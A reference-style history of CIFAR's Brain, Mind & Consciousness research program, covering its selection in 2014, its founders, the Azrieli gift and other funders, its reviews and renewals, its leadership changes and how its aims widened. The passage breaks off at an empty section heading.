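# The CIFAR Brain, Mind and Consciousness Program: Founding and History

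## How CIFAR programs work and when this one was founded

The Brain, Mind & Consciousness program is an international research group that studies consciousness in the sense of subjective experience. A person, animal or system is conscious in this sense if there is something it is like to be it. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a charity in Toronto, chose the program in an open competition in 2014 and renewed it in 2020 and 2026. Adrian Owen and Melvyn Goodale, neuroscientists at Western University in London, Ontario, proposed the program and led it together until 2020. For some years after 2016 it was named after a donor, the Azrieli Foundation, so it appears in older documents as the Azrieli Program in Brain, Mind & Consciousness.

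### What a program consists of

CIFAR was founded in 1982 and is not part of any university. Charbonneau (2013), in *Have a complex question of importance to humanity?*, put its budget at $16 million a year for 12 programs and nearly 400 researchers in 17 countries. That is about $40,000 per researcher before staff costs, far too little to run a brain-imaging laboratory. CIFAR's researchers keep their posts at universities and do their experiments there. CIFAR pays for them to meet and for some of their time.

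CIFAR uses "program" to mean one such group working on one broad question. According to CIFAR's *Research Programs*, a program runs for a five-year term under a director or two co-directors. It has roughly 20 to 40 fellows and advisors, plus two or three Global Scholars, early-career researchers who join for two years. Programs can depart from these norms. The program's own page, CIFAR's *Brain, Mind & Consciousness*, currently lists three co-directors and a total of 19 people, counting the other fellows and the advisors.

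Fellows are the core of a program. CIFAR's *Fellows & Advisors* explains that they join at the invitation of the co-directors and advisors and receive "annual unrestricted research support". The co-directors are also fellows. The advisors, usually six to eight senior scholars, form a committee that guides both the program and CIFAR. Kueneman (2017), in *CIFAR Global Call for Ideas*, told researchers at Western that fellows can use the money to teach less or to pay a student or a postdoctoral researcher, if their department and university allow it.

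CIFAR's grants are small compared with a successful scientist's other grants. Both founders worked at Western's Brain and Mind Institute, which had 34 core members in 2015. The institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) lists grants to those members totaling about $70.8 million over the full life of the awards, of which $360,000 came from CIFAR.

The meetings matter more than the money. Mark Mann's 2019 article in Research Money, *CIFAR adds four new programs to portfolio of international research teams*, describes groups that meet twice a year in different parts of the world, often alongside a conference, with CIFAR covering travel. (Kueneman gives two to three meetings a year.) Participants present unpublished or unfinished work, and attendance is by invitation only, according to CIFAR's page *Invitation-only Meetings*.

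Sheena Josselyn's work is an example of what CIFAR hopes to get from this. Josselyn, a fellow at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, developed a hypothesis about engrams, the physical traces that memories leave in the brain, from discussions at a program meeting. Her experiments in mice then showed that two memories become linked when they involve overlapping groups of neurons. *Brain, Mind and Consciousness*, a project summary by Brain Canada, gives this account. Brain Canada is a foundation that helped fund the program, and Josselyn might have run the experiments anyway.

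Its founding date takes some work to establish, largely because the program has no premises and its members all have jobs elsewhere, so it had no obvious opening day.

### The first Global Call for Ideas

In April 2013 CIFAR launched the Global Call for Ideas, its first open competition for new programs. The call was part of a strategy called "CIFAR 2.0". Research Money's *CIFAR's new strategic vision receives boost with huge response* lists a broader global reach and a "risk-taking culture" among the strategy's pillars.

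Researchers in any country, alone or in small groups, could apply with just a three-page letter of intent, due by June 7, 2013. In *CIFAR Global Call for Ideas seeks world's next important questions*, Alan Bernstein (2017), then CIFAR's president, recalled that CIFAR had wanted the letter to include a question of importance to the world, an outline of how to address it, and examples of the colleagues the applicants would invite. Applicants were therefore proposing possible members long before anyone had the power to appoint a fellow.

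The schedule and the number of finalists changed during the competition. Carleton University's *Have a question with the potential to change the world?* (2013) told its researchers to expect full proposals in January 2014, results in June 2014, and "two or more" new networks with renewable five-year terms. More programs would depend on CIFAR finding partners to fund them. A notice from Western University (2013) described a selection panel that would interview the applicants behind up to ten letters and advance no more than six to the second stage. Seven teams ultimately advanced, and CIFAR set the deadline for full proposals at the end of February 2014. During the second stage, each team was to work with CIFAR staff, hold two workshops over six months and write the full proposal.

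Western News, the university's newspaper, named all seven finalists in September 2013. Besides the consciousness project they were:

- a solar energy project that took its cues from biology
- BrainLight, which proposed to decipher the brain's microcircuitry with optical and computational tools
- a study of life in a changing ocean
- a molecular map of the cell
- a project on microbes and human development
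- a planetary biodiversity survey using DNA barcoding

Owen and Goodale's entry was the only one whose named leaders all came from one university. Another neuroscience entry, BrainLight, had leaders in Ottawa, Québec, Basel and San Diego and did not win.

The four winners were chosen from 262 letters, according to Bernstein in 2017. His figure is the best available because it is the most precise, comes from the head of the organization that received the letters, and agrees with two other reports. Western News gave 260 in its June 2014 report on the winners, and the Canada Excellence Research Chairs, a federal program that funds Owen's research post, gave "more than 260". Western News had reported 280 in September 2013, and none of these sources explains the difference. The earlier count may have included late or incomplete letters, but that is a guess. Four winners out of 262 is about 1.5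 percent, and using 280 would hardly change that.

### Owen and Goodale

Both founders had come to consciousness by way of patients with damaged brains.

Owen moved to Western as Canada Excellence Research Chair in Cognitive Neuroscience and Imaging. In the decade before the call, his team had scanned patients diagnosed as being in a vegetative state, who seemed awake but showed no sign of awareness. The team used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow as a stand-in for brain activity. Some patients' brains responded to what was going on around them, which suggested that a person can be conscious but unable to show it by moving. *How does the brain give rise to the mind?* (Irving, 2024), an article in CIFAR's magazine, reports that researchers have since scanned more than 1,300 such patients and found some level of consciousness in about one in five.

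A later study, from the year the proposal won, used a different method. Lorina Naci, a researcher in Owen's laboratory, and her colleagues showed healthy people an Alfred Hitchcock film during fMRI and looked for a pattern of brain activity that the viewers shared as they followed the film. They then used the film to detect hidden awareness in a patient whom doctors had thought vegetative for 17 years, according to the Brain and Mind Institute's *Annual Report* (2015). Researchers in such cases infer similar experiences from similar brain activity, and a neuroscientist might want philosophers' help in judging whether that inference holds.

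Goodale directed the Brain and Mind Institute and held the Canada Research Chair in Visual Neuroscience. Goodale's best-known work concerns how the cerebral cortex divides visual processing between two pathways. The ventral stream specializes in perceiving objects, and the dorsal stream in directing movements such as reaching and grasping. Some patients with brain damage can accurately guide a hand to an object whose shape they cannot consciously make out, so a good deal of visual processing seems to happen without conscious experience.

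The resulting pitch was for a network of neuroscientists, philosophers, ethicists and clinicians who would work towards a fuller understanding of human consciousness, particularly its biological basis. It mentioned animals only as a contrast.

### From winning proposal to working group

CIFAR announced four winners in June 2014: the consciousness network and the projects on solar energy, the molecules of life and human microbes. None was a functioning program yet. Western News reported that a start-up phase of six to 18 months would follow, in which CIFAR would choose an advisory committee, appoint directors and identify members. The Canada Excellence Research Chairs' notice described this phase as the "final stage" of the competition itself, with an "anticipated launch in 2015".

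Owen and Goodale's formal appointment as co-directors also came after CIFAR selected their proposal. Their institute listed the selection among its highlights of 2014 and the appointment among its highlights of 2015.

The group first met in March 2015, nine months after the selection, to plan "the direction and goals" of the research, according to a June 1 news item on the four new programs (CIFAR, 2015). The item describes the solar energy and microbiome programs' meetings in May and June as their first "full" meetings, but does not use that word for the consciousness program's March meeting, which may have been smaller. It names the co-directors and several donors but no fellows, and CIFAR gave no date for the fellows' appointment. They must have joined in stages, since Anil Seth of the University of Sussex, who later became a co-director, has been a fellow only since 2016, according to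 *Anil Seth named co-director of Azrieli program in Brain, Mind & Consciousness* (Rutka, 2020).

Brain Canada's summary lists 22 researchers from 18 institutions in nine countries, with backgrounds in neuroscience, psychology, computer science, philosophy and ethics. It also names Seth as a fellow, calls the program by its Azrieli name and cites research from 2016, so it describes the early program a year or more after the first meeting. The figure of 22 is therefore not evidence of the size of that meeting. In a July newspaper notice, CIFAR (2015) reported "over 30 institutions in 10 countries" for all four new programs together. In June 2016 Bernstein named four countries to a reporter when describing where the consciousness program drew its members, which were Canada, the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. He may have been listing only the main ones, or the group may have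 grown quickly after that.

Some of the founders' existing contacts later joined the program. Tim Bayne, a philosopher who is now a co-director, was an associate member of Goodale's institute in 2015. Stanislas Dehaene, now one of the program's advisors, joined the institute's scientific advisory board when the board first met that year.

### Which year counts

"Founded" could mean that CIFAR accepted the proposal, that the group began work, or that the program took the name it became known by. Different documents support different years, and CIFAR's page gives two.

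The year 2016 is the easiest to rule out. CIFAR's *Azrieli Foundation makes landmark $10 million gift for advanced research* (2016) announced that the gift "makes possible" the Azrieli Program in Brain, Mind & Consciousness, so a reader could reasonably think the program was new. The donor's name was new in June 2016, but the group had held its first meeting 15 months earlier, under the same two co-directors.

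There is even less evidence that the program was founded in 2019. CIFAR announced a new portfolio of programs that April, and Mann (2019) lists four new programs separately from nine "renewed or continuing" ones. The four new programs came out of CIFAR's second Global Call, and Brain, Mind & Consciousness is not one of them.

The program's page lists "Founded 2014, 2026", followed by "Renewal Dates 2020". Nothing was founded in 2026; someone at CIFAR evidently typed the new renewal year into the wrong field. *CIFAR announces research program decisions for 2025-2026* (Do, 2026) reports that CIFAR's board renewed six programs in March 2026, including this one, and those six are the only programs with the year 2026 in CIFAR's index. The index also prints the consciousness program's dates out of order, as "2014, 2026, 2020", with the contents of the "founded" field before the renewals. CIFAR's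 *Humans & the Microbiome*, the page for a sister program that won the same 2013–14 competition, has the identical entry, but a copy of that page from December 2025 has "Founded 2014" alone.

That leaves 2014 and 2015, and each is partly right. The case for 2015 is that people began working together that year. *CIFAR gets record $10M from Azrieli for advanced research*, published in the Canadian Jewish News in June 2016, says the program had existed for "just over a year", which points to the spring of 2015 and closely fits the March meeting. This is the only account by a news outlet with no stake in the program, but the reporter was summarizing Bernstein's explanation, so it is not quite independent evidence.

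CIFAR's own consistent usage supports 2014. Its page gives that year, and Irving, writing in June 2024, has Owen co-founding the program "ten years ago". Farrow (2020), in *CIFAR completes review of four research programs*, also traces all four programs to the Global Call "in 2014", the year the competition ended, although CIFAR (2018) had dated the same call to 2013, the year it started. The review that Farrow reports took place in the fall of 2019 as the programs' "first 5-year review". That was a little over five years after the selection and about four and a half after the first meeting, so the review doesn't settle which of the two counts as the founding.

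June 2014 is the better founding date for the program, because CIFAR creates its programs and selected this one that month. Work did not begin until March 2015.

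## The Azrieli gift and the program's other funders

On June 9, 2016, fifteen months after the program first met, CIFAR announced a $10 million donation from the Azrieli Foundation. Part of the money went to the consciousness group, which was renamed the Azrieli Program in Brain, Mind & Consciousness. The rest went to the CIFAR Azrieli Global Scholars, which places early-career researchers in programs across CIFAR. CIFAR does not seem to have published how it divided the money between the two.

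### The foundation and its reasons

David Azrieli, who established the foundation, made a fortune in real estate. He was born in Poland, fought in Israel's War of Independence and moved to Canada in 1954, according to CIFAR (2016). His companies were Canpro Investments in Montreal and the Azrieli Group in Tel Aviv. By 2016 his daughter Naomi Azrieli was running the foundation, which also funds education, medical research, Holocaust education, architecture and the arts.

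Naomi Azrieli told The Canadian Jewish News that the foundation saw brain research as "the final frontier of science", and that CIFAR took on "high-risk, high-reward research" that other institutions avoided. In CIFAR's press release (2016), she added that the foundation wanted to back both senior researchers and those starting out, which fits the two halves of the gift. Consciousness is hardly mentioned among these reasons. It appears once in the newspaper article, after brain development and brain disorders, in a list of questions the foundation thought CIFAR was tackling well.

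CIFAR called the donation its largest ever from a philanthropic foundation, while the newspaper called it the largest from any donor. CIFAR's narrower claim allows for a bigger gift from a company or an individual. It is safer to repeat because CIFAR knew its own accounts and the reporter may have dropped the qualifier.

### What the gift made possible

The program was already running before the gift, so the press release's statement that the gift "makes possible" the program is wrong if taken literally. CIFAR had also named several other donors to its new programs a year earlier. Two program researchers, Laurel Trainor and Robert Zatorre, gave talks on music and the brain at the concert where CIFAR celebrated the donation. Four days later, CIFAR described the gift more carefully, saying that it "will support" the program and "enables the launch" of the Global Scholars.

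The first wording might hold in a looser sense. CIFAR chose four new programs in 2014 and needed partners to help pay for them, so the consciousness program might have shrunk or closed early without a large donor. But CIFAR has published nothing showing that the program was at risk of either.

The word "launch" also needs qualifying, because the Azrieli money paid for a new version of something CIFAR already had, at least in name. Consultants who evaluated CIFAR in 2015 surveyed a group already called Global Scholars, according to a later evaluation by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2017), the federal department that funds CIFAR.

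The terms of the new version have barely changed. In its guide for applicants, CIFAR (2026) offers each scholar $100,000 over two years, the same sum as in 2016, to spend on research, students, travel or time away from teaching. Each scholar joins one program as an equal member, attends its meetings and can apply for CIFAR's seed funds, which are small grants for joint projects. Applicants must be in roughly their first five years of running their own research, and postdoctoral fellows cannot apply. CIFAR has accepted an average of 6 percent of eligible applicants since 2016.

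The consciousness program has had at least 15 of these scholars. CIFAR's page for it, *Brain, Mind & Consciousness*, lists 14, the first appointed in 2016 and the latest in 2023. The fifteenth is Alona Fyshe of the University of Alberta, whom CIFAR's 2017–18 annual report, *Convening Great Minds* (2020), counts as a member. Fyshe worked with Craig Chapman, another Alberta scholar in the program, and Joel Zylberberg, a scholar in CIFAR's artificial intelligence program, on recording brain activity outside the laboratory. They combined electroencephalography (EEG), which picks up the brain's electrical signals through the scalp, with eye and motion tracking. Their long-term goal was to record people doing everyday things at home.

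Funding 15 scholars at $100,000 each comes to $1.5 million. One of the scholars, Megan Peters, later became a fellow of the program. The program is recruiting again for the cohort that starts in 2027.

### How far $10 million went

No split of the gift has been published, so the program's share can only be estimated. The Canadian Jewish News reported that both halves would run for five years before a review. If CIFAR spread the money evenly over those years, it had $2 million a year to spend.

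The scholars' share of the gift depends on how many of them it covered. Bernstein, CIFAR's president, told the newspaper that there would be about 30 scholars. Thirty awards would cost $3 million, leaving $7 million for the program, or $1.4 million a year. But 30 may have been the number of scholars at any one time. CIFAR had 33 in 2017–18, when the first two cohorts overlapped, and was appointing about 15 a year. Five cohorts of 15 would cost $7.5 million, leaving the program $500,000 a year.

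Both results are probably too high, because they leave out the cost of the scholars' travel and training and of the staff who ran the scheme. But the foundation may not have paid for every award. The University of Guelph's *CIFAR Azrieli Global Scholars Program for Early Career Researchers*, a notice for the 2025 competition, also credits the Love Family Leadership Development Fund.

CIFAR spent $15.6 million on its 14 research programs in the year to June 2017, an average of about $1.1 million each. The Azrieli money could therefore have covered anywhere from a bit less than half to all of the cost of an average program. The lower part of that range seems more likely, since the program had four other private supporters in 2017–18 and would have needed them less if one donor were paying for everything.

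The $2 million a year was about 9 percent of CIFAR's core revenue of $22.7 million, which excludes a separate federal grant for artificial intelligence. The $2 million was also more than half of the $3.6 million that CIFAR received from foundations that year.

By March 31, 2025, the Azrieli Foundation had given CIFAR at least $20 million, which is at least $10 million on top of the 2016 gift. It is the only donor in CIFAR's top band for lifetime giving. CIFAR does not itemize the additional money, but the scholars scheme would account for a good part of it. The foundation supported ten cohorts, and at about 14 people each, their awards alone would cost about $14 million.

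### What happened to the Azrieli name

In the federal evaluation of March 2017, the consciousness program is the only one of CIFAR's 14 programs with a donor's name. CIFAR still used the donor's name in a headline on March 26, 2020, when it appointed Anil Seth as co-director.

By its 2024–25 impact report, CIFAR was calling the program simply Brain, Mind & Consciousness. In July 2026 the program's page listed its only partner as "Anonymous partner". CIFAR still named at least one other program after a donor, the CIFAR MacMillan Multiscale Human program, which appears in the same impact report.

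The name therefore disappeared at some point in a gap of about five years. CIFAR appears never to have announced or explained the change. The Templeton World Charity Foundation left out "Azrieli" when it described a grant, which began in July 2020, to the program. This is weak evidence that the change came early in the gap, because an outside funder could easily have shortened the name. The anonymous partner could be a new donor or an old one.

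The foundation remained a CIFAR donor after its name was dropped from the program. The impact report lists it among the donors who gave at least $100,000 or made multiyear commitments between January 2024 and March 2025.

The scholars scheme kept the Azrieli name for longer, and the change is easier to date. Khan (2025) announced the 2025–27 cohort on May 22, 2025, in *12 research rising stars named CIFAR Azrieli Global Scholars*, and thanked the foundation for its support. The foundation republished CIFAR's announcement on its own website. By September 9, CIFAR program manager Driedger (2025) was inviting applications to the "CIFAR Global Scholars Program" in a mailing-list post, *Applications Open*.

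CIFAR's *The next generation of research leaders starts here* (2026), which introduced the first cohort under the new name, thanked the foundation as "Founding Partner" of the ten cohorts from 2016 to 2025. It did not explain why the arrangement had ended. The Azrieli name still appears in the August 2026 guide for applicants, in the name of the scholars' leadership training, the job title of the CIFAR executive who runs the scheme, and the titles of the quoted scholars, who all come from the first ten cohorts.

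The foundation's Israeli ties had meanwhile drawn protests, one of which involved CIFAR's scheme. In March 2025 the students' union at Trinity College Dublin condemned the foundation over alleged links to West Bank settlements and the Israeli military. *Trinity Health Science Faculty Promoted a Foundation with Links to Zionist Organisations* (Abramson and Bowes-Fitzpatrick, 2025) connected CIFAR's scheme to an email that in fact advertised two of the foundation's own fellowships in Israel. The foundation replied that it does not operate in the West Bank and has no funding ties to the Israeli military. In an undated statement, *A message from our Chair and CEO*, Azrieli called the foundation a separate body from the Azrieli Group, in which it is a passive minority shareholder. Neither CIFAR nor the foundation has publicly linked the protests to either change of name.

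### Templeton and the winter schools

The Templeton World Charity Foundation, set up by the investor John Templeton, is the only private funder whose grants to the program have published amounts. It has made two grants, both mainly for a winter school on the neuroscience of consciousness.

The program had started the school without Templeton's support. The first school, in 2017–18, brought together 32 trainees for lectures by eight consciousness researchers and two workshops on explaining science to the public.

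Templeton World Charity Foundation's *CIFAR Winter School in the Scientific Study of Consciousness* records a grant of $203,000 for July 2020 to March 2022, centered on a single four-day school. The foundation's *Neuroscience of Consciousness Winter School in CIFAR’s Brain Mind & Consciousness Program* records a second grant of $1,091,815 for August 2022 to July 2027. It describes plans for five schools, one each December from 2022 to 2026, with about 40 participants at each. The amounts are probably in US dollars.

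The second grant works out to about $218,000 per school, or roughly $5,500 per participant. The earlier grant came to a similar $203,000 per school. Some of the money supports the program's other activities, so the schools may cost less.

The program's co-directors and Global Scholars choose the participants, who are senior graduate students and postdoctoral fellows from around the world. Fellows and invited speakers lecture on current research. The students work in groups on tasks such as designing an experiment, have lunch with mentors, and get advice on writing grant applications and on careers in consciousness research. Templeton considers the school part of a wider effort to speed up research on consciousness, so its interest in the program is more specific than the Azrieli Foundation's stated reasons.

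### Brain Canada, Western and the named posts

Brain Canada was a research partner of the program by 2017–18. It now lists the project as completed but does not state how much it gave. Its lifetime giving to CIFAR is between $10 million and $20 million, but that total includes support for other programs, such as those on the microbiome and artificial intelligence, which it was also supporting in 2017–18.

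Western University was the other research partner. Its cash contribution must have been modest, because CIFAR received only $245,000 in total that year from "universities and others", including Western.

The annual report for 2017–18 lists four private supporters besides the Azrieli Foundation: the Henry White Kinnear Foundation, Richard M. Ivey, Michael and Sonja Koerner, and the Larry and Judy Tanenbaum Family Foundation. Two of these families have posts in the program named after them. Adrian Owen is the Koerner Fellow, Liad Mudrik of Tel Aviv University is the Tanenbaum Fellow, and Rafael Malach of the Weizmann Institute of Science is the Tanenbaum Advisor. The program's page lists no post named after Ivey.

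CIFAR does not say how much the families gave for these posts. In total, the Koerners' foundation and Richard and Donna Ivey have each given $2.5 million to $5 million to CIFAR as a whole, and the Tanenbaums' foundation has given $1 million to $2.5 million. The Koerners have been involved with CIFAR for 35 years, and Jacqueline Koerner, Michael's daughter, is a donor and a vice-chair of CIFAR's board.

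### Government money

Governments pay for more of CIFAR than donors do. The accounts for the first full year after the Azrieli gift show where its money came from:

| Source of revenue, year to June 30, 2017 | $ million |
| --- | --- |
| Provincial governments | 6.60 |
| Federal government | 5.77 |
| Foundations | 3.57 |
| Research organizations and universities | 2.67 |
| Individuals | 1.75 |
| Investment income | 1.35 |
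| Corporations | 1.05 |
| Total | 22.76 |

Federal and provincial money made up 54 percent of CIFAR's funding. It pays for CIFAR's work in general, and the consciousness program's share has not been published. The program was named after a private donor, but it also relied on an organization funded mostly by taxpayers.

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada gave CIFAR $119 million between 1987 and early 2017. Its *Grants and Contributions* records a further $35 million for CIFAR's core activities from April 2017 to March 2022. That is $7 million a year, exactly the amount in CIFAR's accounts for 2017–18.

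Private gifts helped CIFAR meet a condition of its federal funding, which required it to raise at least one dollar elsewhere for each federal dollar. Provincial grants also counted. CIFAR raised an average of $1.62 per federal dollar between 2012–13 and 2015–16. The 2015–16 figure was $1.98, which may include the first Azrieli money, since CIFAR's financial year then ended three weeks after the announcement.

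In 2018 CIFAR reported public funding from the federal government and from Ontario, British Columbia, Alberta and Québec. In its 2024–25 impact report, it lists only Alberta and Québec among the provinces, and thanks the federal government for renewing its support through the Strategic Science Fund.

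## Reviews, renewals and the program's place at CIFAR

Regardless of who funds it, a CIFAR program closes at the end of its term unless the board of directors renews it for another term. The consciousness program has been renewed twice, in 2020 and 2026.

### How a review works

Farrow described the review procedure when CIFAR announced the first renewal. A panel of four or five outside researchers with relevant expertise meets in person for two days to assess the program's past five years and its plan for the next five. The panel sits in on part of a program meeting and questions the members, advisors, current leaders and proposed leaders for the next term. A member of CIFAR's Research Council, which advises the president on research programs, attends as an observer.

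Its report covers four points:

- the significance and quality of the research
- how good and effective the leaders are
- whether the team is excellent and suits the question
- the potential impact on scholarship and society

The Research Council discusses the report and helps the president decide whether to recommend renewal or closure. The board then decides. The panel only advises, so a program could in principle get a good scientific report and still close.

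*CIFAR renews programs in AI, child development and quantum materials* (Do, 2025) lists different considerations. CIFAR now asks whether a program still needs its support, whether members have engaged enough with CIFAR's way of working, whether they have a plan for impact that suits CIFAR's strategy, and whether the program complements the others. These questions are mostly about fit with CIFAR. The first could count against a successful group if its members could now raise money and meet without CIFAR.

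CIFAR does not appear to have published the panels' reports on the consciousness program, named the panelists or explained how the board weighed their advice. The remaining source is CIFAR's announcements, in which it praises both the programs it closes and those it keeps. The closest thing to an outside assessment is the second federal evaluation of CIFAR, by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, or ISED (2022). The evaluators conducted 31 interviews and received 219 survey responses, but they evaluated CIFAR as a whole. The consciousness program was not one of the two research programs they chose for case studies.

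### The first review

All four programs from the 2013–14 competition came up for review in the fall of 2019. The board decided in February 2020, and CIFAR announced the results on March 26. It renewed the consciousness, microbiome and solar energy programs and closed the fourth, Molecular Architecture of Life.

Farrow gave no reason for the closure. The announcement credited the program with finding that processes as complicated as vision can be reduced to as few as three key types of reaction, which made a molecular map of the cell look possible. CIFAR said the program would close in 2020/21, but its funding stopped early in that period. According to ISED, CIFAR spent $541,000 on it in the 2020 financial year and nothing in the next, which lasted only nine months because CIFAR changed its accounting dates.

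The same evaluation makes it possible to compare the four programs:

| Program chosen in 2014 | Spending, financial years 2016–2021 ($ million) | Share of CIFAR programs' peer-reviewed articles | Decision in 2020 | Decision in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brain, Mind & Consciousness | 7.08 | 10% | Renewed | Renewed |
| Humans & the Microbiome | 4.36 | 8% | Renewed | Renewed |
| Bio-Inspired Solar Energy | 4.21 | 14% | Renewed | To close by March 2027 |
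| Molecular Architecture of Life | 3.19 | 6% | Closed | – |

Molecular Architecture of Life was the smallest on both measures, partly because it closed before the period ended. The article counts are unreliable because researchers reported their own publications, and the evaluators found implausibly high numbers and double-counting. The solar energy program had the largest share of the four, yet CIFAR is now closing it.

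### The second review

On March 4, 2026, CIFAR announced the results for seven programs. Do reported that the board had renewed six of them: the consciousness and microbiome programs, and all four that CIFAR had added in 2019. The seventh, Accelerated Decarbonization, will end by March 31, 2027.

Accelerated Decarbonization is the newer name of the solar energy program. Its members had moved from imitating photosynthesis to capturing carbon dioxide and turning it into fuel, and their work had helped create a company, Sora Fuel. Do called the closure a "difficult decision" and, in the closest CIFAR came to giving a reason, mentioned that the reviews consider alignment with its interdisciplinary model. Once the program ends, two of the four winners from 2014 will remain.

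CIFAR usually renews the programs it reviews. In the rounds announced in 2020, 2025 and 2026, it renewed 12 of 15 programs and closed the other three, including Quantum Information Science, which had been running since 2002.

A five-year term starting in February 2020 would have ended in early 2025, about a year before the second renewal. CIFAR has not explained the gap, but part of it may be because terms started later than the decisions to renew them. CIFAR expected Molecular Architecture of Life to close in 2020/21, so the first terms of the other three programs may also have run into that year. If their second terms began in April 2021 and lasted five years, they would have ended in March 2026, the month of the announcement.

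That can't be the whole explanation, because the four programs announced in April 2019 had their first review in the same round, nearly seven years later. The pandemic is a plausible reason for a general delay. CIFAR moved its meetings online, and ISED heard in interviews that this could be hard on newer programs whose members had yet to build relationships. CIFAR may have given all programs extra time to make up for this, but that is a guess. Earlier terms seem to have been shorter. Learning in Machines & Brains, a CIFAR program on artificial intelligence and neuroscience, started in 2004 and was renewing for its fifth term in 2025, so its first four terms averaged a little over five years.

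The 2026 announcement does not give the length of the new terms. If they last the usual five years, the consciousness program's next review should come around 2030 or 2031.

### Changes of leadership

Anil Seth replaced Goodale as co-director for the second term, and Owen stayed on. CIFAR announced this on the same day as the first renewal, but Vowles (2020), in *Neuroscientist named co-director with leading consciousness research program*, had already reported it on the University of Sussex website by January 20. CIFAR had therefore chosen a leader for the second term before its board approved that term. This order makes sense because review panels question the proposed leaders, and Seth had probably been through the review as a candidate.

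Goodale stayed on as a fellow and now chairs the advisory committee. Rutka reported that Seth hoped to work more with other CIFAR programs.

Tim Bayne of Monash University and Liad Mudrik of Tel Aviv University, both already fellows, became co-directors in 2024, most likely in the second half of the year. Irving described Owen as one of two co-directors in June, and Khan (2024) reported Bayne and Mudrik's appointment on December 12 in *Shaping the Future*, a roundup of the year's appointments. *Tim Bayne*, a profile on the neuroscience news site The Transmitter, also lists him as a co-director.

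Khan did not mention Owen, and CIFAR does not seem to have announced that Owen was stepping down. CIFAR's impact report for 2024–25 lists Seth, Bayne and Mudrik as the co-directors and Owen as a fellow. The member list on the program's page gives the same roles, although an older passage on that page about Owen's research on long COVID still calls him a co-director.

After that change, neither founder led the program. Bayne is its first co-director from philosophy. The first two co-directors worked at the same Ontario university, while the current three work in Australia, Israel and the United Kingdom. Only three of the 19 fellows and advisors on the program's page, about 16 percent, are based in Canada: Owen, Goodale and Laurel Trainor of McMaster University. Across all of CIFAR's research programs between 2016 and 2021, the share based in Canada was 39 percent by ISED's count, which also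 included the Global Scholars.

### Size and position in the portfolio

CIFAR had 13 programs in April 2019, and Farrow (2019), in *CIFAR announces new research programs and AI Chairs*, listed them under four themes. The consciousness program was under "Individuals & Society" with Child & Brain Development and two programs about belonging and who benefits from innovation. Learning in Machines & Brains, the artificial intelligence program, was under "Information & Matter" with the solar and quantum programs.

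CIFAR had 15 programs by 2024–25. It now sorts its programs into five "impact clusters" and places the Brain, Mind and Consciousness program in two of them, "Decoding Complex Brains and Data" and "Shaping the Future of Human Health". The clusters probably matter more than the old themes did, because fit with them is one consideration in a program's review.

Spending is a clearer measure of the program's standing. In the 2016 financial year the program spent $679,000, which ranked eleventh of CIFAR's 14 programs. Spending rose to $881,000 in 2017, the first full year after the Azrieli gift, then to $1.63 million in 2018 and $1.90 million in 2019. It was CIFAR's most expensive program every year from 2018 to 2021. Over the six financial years to 2021 it cost $7.1 million, ahead of Quantum Materials at $5.6 million. That was about 12 percent of CIFAR's direct spending on its programs, and the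 program accounted for 10 percent of their articles.

### Two neighboring programs

Two other CIFAR programs study the brain, and both are older. Learning in Machines & Brains, CIFAR's best-known success, studies how people and machines learn. It grew out of a program that Geoffrey Hinton launched in 2004. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who led the program or its predecessor, shared the Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, for work on deep learning. According to Do, the program's members plan to combine machine learning with neuroscience in the current term to build larger brain-inspired models.

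The consciousness program overlaps in its methods and in some of the systems it studies. Learning and intelligence are abilities that researchers can measure by giving a system a task, but a good score does not establish whether the system is conscious.

Researchers in the Child & Brain Development program study why some children thrive and others do not. They examine how genes and environments interact, and why the brain is especially sensitive to experience at certain ages. They work at every level from cells to societies and study several species.

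Irving's article on the two programs shows that the boundary is looser here. Lucina Uddin, a Global Scholar in the consciousness program, studies children. Uddin's team scanned the brains of 7- to 12-year-olds with and without autism and found that both groups used the same regions for a task but might differ in the order and timing of the activity. Tomás Ryan, a scholar in Child & Brain Development, studies how mice forget. Ryan's team modifies brain cells so that light makes them fire. After a mouse has forgotten a learned behavior, stimulating the cells involved in the original memory can bring the behavior back, which suggests that the mouse still had the memory but could not retrieve it. This work is close to Sheena Josselyn's research on linked memories, which came out of the consciousness program.

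Which program a researcher belongs to therefore depends partly on whose meetings they attend. CIFAR has also tried to bring members of different programs together. In March 2018, 39 fellows from seven programs met in Toronto for two days at its first Brain Symposium. Josselyn planned the sessions with one colleague each from Learning in Machines & Brains, Child & Brain Development and Humans & the Microbiome. According to CIFAR, the sessions covered autism, Alzheimer's disease, vision, language and the role of gut and other microbes in brain health, and consciousness researchers exchanged ideas with deep learning researchers.

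It is easier to organize meetings like this than to show that they led to research. The best candidate is a project on the roots of consciousness in infants. Fellows from two CIFAR programs began it with a CIFAR seed grant, worth up to $50,000, and in 2019–20 won $2.5 million from the Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council, a federal funding agency. ISED does not name the two programs, but the subject suggests they were the consciousness program and Child & Brain Development.

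Global Scholars have done much of the other joint work. They make up less than a tenth of CIFAR's researchers but have taken part in about a third of the projects with seed grants. The work on recording brain activity outside the laboratory was one example. More recently, Guillaume Dumas of the Université de Montréal, a scholar in the consciousness program from 2023 to 2025, joined members of Learning in Machines & Brains and two other programs on a project about climate cooperation. To look for realistic ways of getting people to cooperate, they are building an AI model in which many simulated decision-makers with human biases learn by trial and error. Its first application is water management. The project draws on social neuroscience and has little to do with consciousness.

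## How the program's aims have changed

In 2014 CIFAR backed a plan to study human consciousness. By 2026 it described the same program as covering nonhuman animals and "synthetic biological systems" too. The role of artificial intelligence (AI) changed from one description to the next:

| Year | Whose consciousness | Main emphasis | Role of AI | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2014 | Humans | Biological basis, link to neurological disease | None | Western News |
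| About 2016 | Not specified | Nature, function, biology, origins and disorders of consciousness | None, though some members were computer scientists | Brain Canada |
| 2020 | Humans | Brain mechanisms, plus education, art, technology and policy | A technology of special interest | Farrow |
| 2024–25 | Humans, animals, machines and organoids | Detecting consciousness | Something to test | CIFAR |
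| 2026 | Humans, nonhuman animals and "synthetic biological systems" | Evolutionary functions, markers for detection, diversity of human experience | A contributing discipline | Do |

The organoids in question are small, brain-like structures that scientists grow from stem cells.

### From human biology to virtual reality

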